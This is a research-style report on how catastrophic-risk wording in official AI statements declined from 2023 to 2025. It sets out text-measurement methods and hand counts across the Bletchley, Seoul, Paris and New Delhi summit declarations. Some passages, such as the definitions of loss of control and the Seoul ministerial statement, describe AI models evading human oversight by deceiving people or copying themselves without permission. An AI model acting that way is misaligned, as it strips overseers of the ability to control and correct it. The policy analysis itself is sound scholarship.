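# How far catastrophic-risk language declined in official AI statements, 2023–2025

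## What was said about catastrophic AI risk in 2023, and by whom?

Catastrophic-risk language is wording that names very large harms from artificial intelligence (AI): human extinction, existential risk, catastrophic harm, or the loss of human control over AI systems. Several governments adopted it in 2023. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). By 2025, many of the same governments spoke mainly of innovation, competitiveness and dominance. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traced the change through the G7, NATO, the AI summits and national legislatures. Kraus relies on a long series of examples, which is a reasonable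 way to identify a shift but gives only weak evidence of its size.

Scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies circulated this wording in the spring of 2023, before the governments adopted it.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, warning that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022). According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

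According to Kraus, 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its launch. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Google's managers declared a "code red", and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Public alarm and commercial competition therefore began in the same months.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, is an American nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. The letter became news a week later, when Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed it. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May, and 31,810 by August 2026.

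Anyone can add a name to the online form, so who signed is more informative than how many did. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The list contains no head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, three of the leading developers, and no serving minister or legislator. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, was the signatory with the closest ties to politics.

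The dangers raised in the letter range from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". Its main text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". The word "race" appears twice, both times referring to a danger.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day. This time the heads of the three developers signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as Bill Gates and professors at Chinese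 universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign, and that the centre had checked signatories by email or personal contact. Bengio, Russell and a few others had signed the earlier text as well.

There were again few politicians. The prominent names include Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. They also include Kersti Kaljulaid and Angela Kane, who by then had left their posts as president of Estonia and UN disarmament chief.

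Company heads whose names are missing from the letter's list signed the statement, probably in large part because it demanded less of them. A laboratory that accepted the letter would have had to stop its most valuable work for half a year, whereas the statement proposes no measure and gives no probability or date. The organisers intended this. They wrote in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might make it easier. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on an online forum, they hoped to move the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. A text written for that purpose can change what people are willing to say, but it is poor evidence of how likely each signatory thought extinction was, or of what they would give up to prevent it.

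Journalists questioned the signatories' motives at once. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company benefits when people believe its product could end the world, because they will also believe it is powerful. That explanation fits the chief executives better than Hinton, who signed as an emeritus professor, or the specialists in climate and nuclear weapons who had no AI to sell.

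### What the terms cover

Extinction, the narrowest of the terms, means that everyone dies. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which some people survive but humanity's prospects are permanently and drastically reduced.

Catastrophic harm starts at a much lower level than extinction. California defined catastrophic risk in Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly and a law firm's briefing, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving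 expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A bad rail accident kills about 50 people, so a legislator who warns of "catastrophic risk" in this sense may mean an event more than a hundred million times smaller than the extinction a scientist warns of.

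Loss of control is even harder to define. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no agreed one. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, limits the term to cases with no clear path to regaining control, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers even a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which, read literally, includes quite small incidents.

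Stix and colleagues then placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for how severe the harm is and one for how hard it is to stop. They marked off three degrees:

- "Deviation" does some harm, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- "Bounded loss of control" does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as when humanity dies out.

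The phrase alone does not tell a reader which of these a speaker means.

Ordinary harms, such as bias, fraud and breaches of privacy, already happen and affect people one case at a time, though they can be serious. The Bletchley governments discussed bias and privacy in one paragraph and the most capable models in another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts both scams and biological weapons in the first group. It also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The series therefore reduced its attention to ordinary harms but kept its attention to extreme ones.

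Competition language treats AI as a contest for advantage, with words such as "race", "win", "lead", "dominance" and "competitiveness". For example, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A text can use both competition and catastrophic-risk language, and the same word can serve either purpose. The signatories of the pause letter, for instance, used "race" to condemn one.

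Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. AI safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of control, while AI security, in official use since 2025, mostly covers national-security and criminal threats. Kraus describes a belief among some US Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. That belief would give officials a reason to avoid the phrase, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

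### Which texts are official, and who writes them

A text is official when a government, a group of governments or an office-holder issues it in that capacity, or when a legislature enters it in its record. This includes summit declarations, national strategies, executive orders, hearings and ministers' speeches, but not the pause letter or the extinction statement. How officials produce a text affects what can be concluded from a change in its wording.

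Diplomats negotiate a declaration until every party can accept it, so any party may get a word removed. The inclusion of "catastrophic" at Bletchley meant that none of the 28 countries, including China and the United States, had insisted on removing it, not that all of them were equally worried. The absence of a word is just as ambiguous. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a *Times* report that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk in the 2025 Paris statement, which it then refused to sign. The report is second-hand, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is not a neutral observer, since he had signed the pause letter. If it is right, one government's objection shaped a text that dozens of others signed.

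The signatories also differ from text to text. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement the next day (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

A government can change the wording of its own documents within days of an election, because it doesn't need other countries to agree. Trump's order gave three White House officials 180 days to draft an action plan with other departments. The plan, "Winning the AI Race", was published on 23 July 2025 and proposed more than 90 federal actions, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden. Such a change in wording shows what the new government wants to say, but not whether anyone who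 served in the old one has changed their mind.

Speeches and hearings contain a person's own words, although staff often draft them. They come closest to showing what an individual thinks, or at least is willing to say in public. Not all testimony at hearings comes from officials, because legislators also invite outsiders. Altman held no office when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, but his words still entered an official record.

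The International AI Safety Report is only partly an official statement. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, and the British government's AI Security Institute helps to run its secretariat. But Bengio and colleagues state that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so it is better evidence of what scientists told governments than of what governments believed.

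### Chronology, November 2022 to February 2026

The entries on the G7, the Paris summit and the British institute are based on Kraus. Those for February 2026 are based on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing by the think tank BISI.

| Date | Event | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Private |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | Private |
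| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Private |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Government's own |
| October 2023 | The G7 issues its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers | Negotiated |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments agree the Bletchley Declaration | Negotiated |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Governments sign two texts at the Seoul summit | Negotiated |
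| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 | Government's own |
| February 2025 | The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the Paris statement | Negotiated |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | Government's own |
| June 2025 | G7 leaders issue a Statement on AI for Prosperity | Negotiated |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Government's own |
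| 29 September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53 | Government's own |
| Autumn 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its Statement on Superintelligence | Private |
| 3 February 2026 | Bengio's team publishes the second International AI Safety Report | Commissioned by governments |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit | Negotiated |

The private texts did not soften as the official ones did. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By August 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures on the statement, about four times as many as on the pause letter. Signatures on open forms are a rough measure of public concern, but they do not suggest that it had died out.

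### Two questions

Measuring how much official wording changed between 2023 and 2025 requires comparing official texts of the same kind. Many writers take a large change for granted. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, opens by describing a shift in global discourse from safety and ethics to rapid action and innovation. He finds growing polarisation after ChatGPT, but his data are 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, so they cannot show how governments' wording changed.

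Governments may have adopted the language of catastrophe in 2023 because it committed them to nothing, in which case they could drop it later without anybody changing their mind. Some of the evidence from that year supports this explanation, especially how readily company heads signed a sentence that did not bind them to anything. Other evidence suggests more serious intent. Britain announced £100 million in early 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the governments at Bletchley set up a scientific assessment that was still being published in 2026.

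## How can a change in official wording be measured?

To measure a change in wording, a researcher needs two comparable sets of texts, a rule for what to count, and a way to check how much the result depends on a few words. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes happen either when the researcher chooses the texts and words or when a reader treats different wording as proof that somebody changed their mind.

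### Texts, words and rates

Two texts are comparable if the same kind of body wrote them for the same purpose. A summit declaration is best compared with the next declaration in the series, and an executive order with another executive order. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) studied eight European Union documents and found a move from ethics towards the enforcement of rules. But the four documents from 2019 and 2020 are non-binding advice from an expert group, while the four from 2024 and 2025 are the EU's AI Act, two sets of guidelines on applying it and a code of practice. A law has to deal with enforcement, so a large part of the shift would appear even if EU officials had not changed their views.

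Researchers who start their comparison in 2023 can also mistake a return to earlier language for a new development. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, examined policy documents from before ChatGPT, which already presented AI as a source of economic growth and competitiveness and as a way to address problems such as disease and climate change.

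The researcher then writes a word list, preferably before reading the later texts, since it is tempting to add words that exaggerate the contrast. A short list misses paraphrases, while a long one picks up irrelevant uses. For example, "lead" belongs on a list of competition words, but it would also match "AI could lead to job losses." Someone has to read each match in context and discard the irrelevant ones.

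Raw counts mislead because longer texts contain more of everything. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. By raw counts, even "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words, simply because Republicans had said more. Dividing by length removes this problem:

rate per 1,000 words = (uses of the term ÷ words in the text) × 1,000

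A rate is informative only alongside the word count and document length behind it, because a single use of a term can produce a high rate in a short text. One use of "extinction" in the 22-word extinction statement gives a rate of 45 per 1,000 words. A national strategy of 20,000 words would need about 900 uses to match it.

### How much weight a ratio can carry

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a declaration of 1,300 words contains 20 uses of the words on a list, and that its successor, with 800 words, contains 2. The rates are 15.4 and 2.5 per 1,000 words, and the ratio between them is about 6.2. The usual 95% interval for such a ratio is

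exp( ln(ratio) ± 1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b) )

where a and b are the two counts, ln is the natural logarithm and exp reverses it. Epidemiologists compare rates of disease in this way, and the documentation of zepid, a software library for them, contains the same square root as the standard error. If the texts were random samples, intervals built like this would contain the true ratio about 95 times in 100.

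Here the interval runs from about 1.4 to 26, which is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 30 to 96 per cent. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the count of 2, because 1/2 is ten times as large as 1/20. If the drafters had used one more listed word in the second text, the ratio would be 4.1, and with one fewer it would be 12.3. Ten times as much text at the same rates would narrow the interval to between 3.9 and 9.7.

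The upper limit of even this wide interval is probably too low. A contributor to the Stack Exchange thread *Comparing incidence rates*, who takes the formula from a biostatistics textbook, warns that it holds only for large enough samples. Statistics programs such as Stata can calculate exact limits. In an example from Stata's documentation, with 41 cases against 15, the exact interval is 1.01 to 3.61, and the formula gives nearly the same result, 1.03 to 3.35. But for the invented declarations, the exact limits are about 1.5 and 54, and the upper limit is about double the one from the formula.

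The formula fails if either count is zero, because 1/0 is undefined. A common remedy, which Monroe and colleagues describe, is to add 0.5 to the counts. With 20 uses against none, this gives a ratio of about 25 and an interval from 1.5 to more than 400.

Two short declarations can therefore show the direction of a large change, but they can't give a precise estimate of its size. For a moderate change, they may not even show the direction. If the first text had contained 8 listed words instead of 20, the ratio would be 2.5 and the interval would run from 0.5 to 12, which would not rule out a rise.

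Some linguists would object to calculating an interval, because an interval describes the error from random sampling, and diplomats negotiated the words of a declaration, sometimes one at a time. Kilgarriff (2005) argued in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that people never choose words randomly, so the hypothesis that two bodies of text differ only by chance is never true, and with enough text a researcher can almost always reject it.

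Uses of a word also cluster in particular texts. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give the example of the name Matilda in British fiction, which male authors used 408 times and female authors 169 times. All 408 of the men's uses were in one text. If every word is treated as independent, the probability of a gap like this arising by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Tests that allow for clustering give a probability between 19 and 78 per cent. Lijffijt and colleagues recommend comparing whole texts rather than single words. This is rarely possible for summits, because each one produced only one or two declarations.

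Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, uses the complete works of Shakespeare and Jane Austen to raise a different problem. Someone who has counted every word an author wrote has no larger population left to estimate, and the same is true of someone who has counted every word of the Bletchley Declaration. A reviewer suggested treating the works as a sample of everything Shakespeare and Austen could have written. Koplenig replied that such a sample is not random, because unwritten texts have no chance of being included. The reviewer's idea is more appealing for diplomatic texts than for Austen's novels, since another week of talks might well have changed the wording slightly, but nobody knows how likely each alternative was.

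Koplenig proposes a permutation test instead. The researcher pools the measurements, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. This test doesn't need the imaginary population, but it is still limited by the shortage of texts. There are only 20 ways to divide six declarations into an "early" three and a "late" three, so even the most extreme result would occur in 1 shuffle out of 20. With two in each group, it would occur in 1 out of 6.

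An interval is still a rough gauge of how much a ratio depends on a few words, but it does not give the probability that governments became less worried.

### Methods that go beyond a word list

A word list finds only what its author thought of. Weighted log-odds, the method that Monroe and colleagues recommend for ranking words, starts from every word in two collections and looks for the ones that best distinguish them. The odds of a word are its uses divided by all the other words in the collection. The difference between the two collections is the difference between the logarithms of these odds:

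δ = ln[ (a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α) ] − ln[ (b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α) ]

Here a and b are again the counts, and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths. The researcher adds α imaginary uses of the word to each side, within α₀ imaginary words in total. These additions, the prior, follow the word's frequency in a larger background collection, such as Senate speeches on all subjects, and they pull the estimate towards no difference. The last step is to divide δ by its standard error:

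z = δ ÷ √( 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α) )

A word's change in use is conventionally considered statistically significant if its z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the example of the invented declarations, adding a prior of 1,000 words in which the term occurs 5 times reduces the odds ratio from 6.2 to 2.8 but leaves z near 2.4.

The Senate speeches show why the weighting is necessary. When Monroe and colleagues ranked words by the plain difference in rates, common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. Ranking by unweighted log-odds gave odd results, including word stems for "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". With the weighting and the prior, words such as "infant", "brutal" and "alive" moved up the Republican list, which reflect what the parties were arguing about.

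Weighted log-odds can find unexpected vocabulary, so it is a good check on a word list. It does not distinguish praise from criticism. In summit texts, the most distinctive words may well be the summit locations, "Bletchley" and "Paris". The threshold is also lenient when many words are compared. Among 2,000 words with no real difference, about 100 would pass it by chance.

Topic models group words that tend to occur together, without a word list chosen in advance. In the older type, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. BERTopic, a newer type, uses a language model to turn passages into numbers that reflect their meaning, then clusters similar passages. In a master's thesis, *A Comparative Study with LDA and BERTopic*, Söderwall and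 Telešova (2025) tried both on national AI policies. LDA did better on statistical measures of quality, but people found BERTopic's topics easier to interpret, so the measures offer little help in deciding which model to use.

Golpayegani and colleagues used BERTopic to obtain 227 clusters from their eight documents, but could not interpret about 14 per cent of them. They had adjusted the model until it found at least three topics in each document. Topic models show what a large collection is mostly about, but they are poor at finding one alarming sentence in a long strategy, because a single sentence rarely forms a topic. A related method, semantic network analysis, maps which words appear near one another, and researchers have applied it to EU, US and Chinese texts.

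Hand coding is the traditional alternative. *Text as data*, an overview of the field, describes content analysis as people sorting texts into categories that the researcher has defined. A coder can recognise that "machines we can no longer switch off" refers to loss of control, even though it contains none of the usual words. Coders can also look for what a text leaves out. Ulnicane did this and found that policy documents promised both economic growth and social benefits without discussing whether the two were compatible.

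The drawback is that people disagree, and simple percentages hide how much. Suppose two coders read 100 passages, each marks 10 as catastrophic-risk language, and they agree on 6 of these. They also agree on 86 passages that neither marked, which makes 92 per cent agreement. But two coders who each marked 10 passages at random would agree on 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

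kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Rare categories are especially prone to this problem, and catastrophic-risk language is rare in most official texts.

A language model can do the coder's job for many more passages. The researcher gives it a definition and a scale, perhaps from 0 for no concern to 5 for extreme concern, and asks it to score each passage. Researchers have scored members of the US Congress this way. A capable model handles paraphrase and negation far better than a word count does. But its scores can shift with the wording of the instructions or a new version of the model, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the score. A model trained on thousands of articles about Donald Trump's AI policy might also score an ambiguous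 sentence differently when his name is attached, so it makes sense to remove names and dates first. Researchers also need to check the scores against passages that people have coded independently, ideally with the same attention to chance agreement.

### What can go wrong

A term that was rare at the start has almost no room to decline, a problem known as the floor effect. Suppose a declaration of 1,300 words contains "extinction" once and the next, of 800 words, does not. At an unchanged rate, the second text would contain 0.6 uses on average, and if uses were randomly distributed, it would have none 54 per cent of the time. The most dramatic words are therefore often the least useful for measuring a decline. A word missing from both texts cannot show whether concern fell between them.

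Simple word counts also go wrong when a speaker negates or criticizes an idea. If a speaker complains of "hand-wringing about safety", a count of the word "safety" would treat the complaint the same as a promise to fund safety research. Counts of competition words have the same problem, because a text can use "race" as a warning, as the pause letter did.

Counting how often a word appears doesn't show whether its meaning has changed. "Security" may mean protecting an AI model against hackers in one text and protecting the nation against foreign powers in a later one, yet both uses are counted the same way.

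Translation can make official wording appear to change when the original has not. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so two translators can turn the same official phrase into "AI safety" in one year and "AI security" in another. A government's own English version, where one exists, is the safest text to count, but it is still worth comparing a few key passages with the original.

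A summit's name and agenda also affect the count. Each mention of the "AI Safety Summit" in a text from Bletchley adds a use of "safety" that reflects no particular concern. The next summits had other names, so the count would fall even if the rest of the text stayed the same. An analyst can easily exclude names from the count but can't easily remove the effect of the agenda. When a host devotes a meeting to jobs and development, delegates have less reason to mention catastrophe. That choice may be important evidence about the host, but it is weaker evidence about the other signatories.

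The easiest error is to pick texts because they fit the story. Comparing the negotiated Bletchley Declaration with Trump's own order of January 2025 makes the change look enormous, while comparing the two editions of the International AI Safety Report makes it look negligible. The best protection is to choose a series in advance, such as every declaration from the main AI summits, and count every text in it, including those that don't fit the pattern. Even in a complete series, the average can change because different people are speaking, which is known as a composition effect.

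### Word lists and verb scale

The counts in the following sections use the lists below. They include singular and plural forms and different verb tenses.

| List | Words that count | Uses to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk language | "extinction"; "existential" with "risk", "threat" or "danger"; "catastrophe", "catastrophic"; "loss of control", "lose control" | Natural catastrophes that AI might help to predict; control over data or borders |
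| Competition language | "race"; "win"; "lead", "leader", "leadership"; "dominate", "dominant", "dominance"; "compete", "competition", "competitive", "competitiveness" | "Race" as ethnicity; "lead to" meaning "cause"; "leaders" meaning heads of government; competition law |
| Safety | "safe", "safely", "safety" | Names of summits and institutes |
| Security | "secure", "security" | Names of institutes and ministries; social security |

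The catastrophic-risk total excludes the words "safety" and "security" because most uses of them concern much smaller harms. They are counted separately. All counts, including the total number of words, cover the body of the official English text and exclude its title, footnotes and list of signatories. A phrase such as "loss of control" counts as one use. Negative and critical uses are included, but their number is also given separately so that readers can subtract them.

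A count says nothing about what the parties promised to do. For that, the scheme grades the verb that governs each passage on risk.

| Level | Typical verbs | What the parties do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "noted", "took note of", "recalled" | Record a matter without endorsing a view of it |
| 2 | "recognise", "acknowledge", "affirm", "agree that"; plain statements with "is" | Accept something as true |
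| 3 | "welcome", "encourage", "call on" | Favour action, often by somebody else |
| 4 | "intend", "aim", "resolve" | Announce action of their own |
| 5 | "commit", "undertake", "agree to", "shall" | Bind themselves, at least politically |

Hedges such as "potential", "may" and "where appropriate" go into a separate column, since they can weaken a verb at any level. The Bletchley passage on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is at level 2 with one hedge, "potential". The governments accepted that the danger existed, but that passage did not oblige them to act on it.

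The levels are ranks, and the steps between them may not be equal, so averaging them would be misleading. The useful figure is the highest level that a text attaches to catastrophic risk. "We note the risk of loss of control" and "we commit to preventing loss of control" each add one to the word count, but the first is level 1 and the second is level 5.

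## How did the AI summit declarations change from Bletchley Park to New Delhi?

The AI summits are the best series for measuring the change in official wording, because governments met four times between November 2023 and February 2026 and published a joint text each time. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Park text and not at all in the New Delhi text. Most of the decline happened between the Seoul summit of May 2024 and the Paris summit of February 2025. No main summit text contained the words "extinction" or "existential".

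### The counts

There are five texts to compare, because Seoul produced two. Leaders signed the short *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). A day later, ministers from a larger group of countries signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full Paris statement with a list of signatories, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) did the same for New Delhi.

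The counts in the table are new and were made by hand from the official English texts, under the rules above. They exclude section headings, the general phrase "AI safety institutes" and a reference at Seoul to "social safety nets". "Risk" includes "risk-based", and "innovation" includes "pro-innovation". The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words. The hand counts of text length may be off by a few words, which would barely change the rates.

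| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | May 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
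| Length in words | 1,135 | 656 | 1,715 | 796 | 891 |
| Safe, safety | 14 (12.3) | 10 (15.2) | 20 (11.7) | 5 (6.3) | 0 |
| Risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (6.1) | 22 (12.8) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 8 (4.7) | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (3.0) | 13 (7.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation, innovative | 2 (1.8) | 5 (7.6) | 7 (4.1) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.5) |
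| Inclusive, inclusivity | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.6) | 6 (3.5) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| Secure, security | 1 (0.9) | 2 (3.0) | 10 (5.8) | 2 (2.5) | 3 (3.4) |

Sources disagree slightly about how many signed. Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 61 signatories for Paris, one more than Canada's list. For New Delhi, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88, while the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89. The Indian ministry's list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 92. The table's figure of 28 for the Bletchley Declaration excludes New Zealand, which joined in October 2024.

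The extinction warning that readers may remember from 2023 is probably the Center for AI Safety's statement, which scientists and company heads, rather than governments, signed five months before Bletchley. The Bletchley declaration used "catastrophic" once. The word's absence from the Paris statement is weak evidence of a change on its own, because a text that short would lack it about half the time if drafters used it randomly at the Bletchley rate. "Loss of control" is also missing from all five texts, although the Bletchley declaration twice mentioned "issues of control".

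The measurable decline is in the milder words "risk", "frontier", "safety" and, after Seoul, "severe". "Risk" was about 12.6 times as frequent at Bletchley as in Paris, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 95, so its use clearly fell, but by an uncertain amount. "Frontier" went from eight uses at Bletchley to none in Paris. At Bletchley's rate, the Paris statement would have contained between five and six, and random variation would produce zero only about once in 270 tries. The drop in "safety" is less certain than most commentary suggests. Its rate halved between Bletchley and Paris, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.7 to 5.5, does not rule out a small rise. The word did not disappear until New Delhi.

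The Seoul texts also show no clear decline in this language, contrary to the usual account of a gradual shift. An analysis by Anda Bologa for CEPA, another Washington think tank, treats Seoul as the first stage of that shift and New Delhi as the end. Taken together, the two Seoul texts have a rate of 12.7 for "safety", against 12.3 at Bletchley, and 6.3 for "frontier", against 7.0. "Risk" fell from 15.9 to 11.0, which is within the range that chance could produce. Seoul did widen the agenda, as Bologa writes, and its leaders' declaration is mild, but its ministers' statement has about 690 words on safety and about 350 on innovation.

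Innovation was mentioned more often at Seoul than before and has stayed roughly level since, with the Paris statement mentioning it slightly less often than the Seoul texts, so it did not simply replace risk. None of the five texts contains competition language. The only matches are "leaders" meaning heads of government, "led to", and "industry-led". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke in Paris of a global AI race, according to Caroli, but rival governments have little reason to sign a joint text about beating one another. The summit texts can therefore show risk language disappearing, but any growth in competition language has to be looked for in other sources.

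### The strongest passages

At Bletchley, governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, rather than from AI in general. They went slightly beyond acknowledging the danger and resolved to intensify their cooperation on the specific risks of frontier AI and, "as appropriate", to act on them, which is level 4 on the scale of verbs. The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, which left each country free to decide what cooperation required of it.

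The Seoul Declaration is much weaker. Its strongest passage recognises that organisations developing frontier AI have a "particular responsibility", without describing what could go wrong. The leaders also supported efforts to create AI safety institutes, and annexed a statement of intent on safety science, which is not in the table.

The ministers who met the next day wrote the most alarming passage in the series, though it contains none of the words on the catastrophic-risk list. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability to help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised a danger that amounts to loss of control, a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. The passage hedges with "could" and "potential", and its verb, "recognize",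 is at level 2, the same as in Bletchley's passage on catastrophe. A count of the listed words would fall from one to zero between Bletchley and Seoul, but a human coder would probably see the ministers becoming more specific about what they feared.

The ministers were less willing to commit themselves. They used "committed" four times, always about innovation, inclusivity or progress in AI, and never in the section on safety, where they encouraged, acknowledged, affirmed and planned. The UK government blurred this distinction in its press release on the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, by claiming that countries "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards". In the signed text, the ministers only acknowledged the need to prevent misuse and misalignment, including by working with developers on safeguards.

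The Paris statement uses "risk" once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which is level 4 but has little to do with catastrophe. One 69-word paragraph deals with safety. In it, participants praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation, but say of the promises made there only that "we note the voluntary commitments". The statement doesn't describe the dangers that had worried participants at those summits.

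The closest passage in the New Delhi declaration reads like a rewrite of one from Bletchley. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The shared wording suggests that the drafters worked from the older text, though it may be coincidence. If they did, they weakened the sentence in three places, replacing "risks" with "security aspects", "especially urgent" with "important" and "affirm" with "noting". This is better evidence of deliberate softening than a fall in the rate of catastrophic-risk language, which can happen simply because a text covers other subjects.

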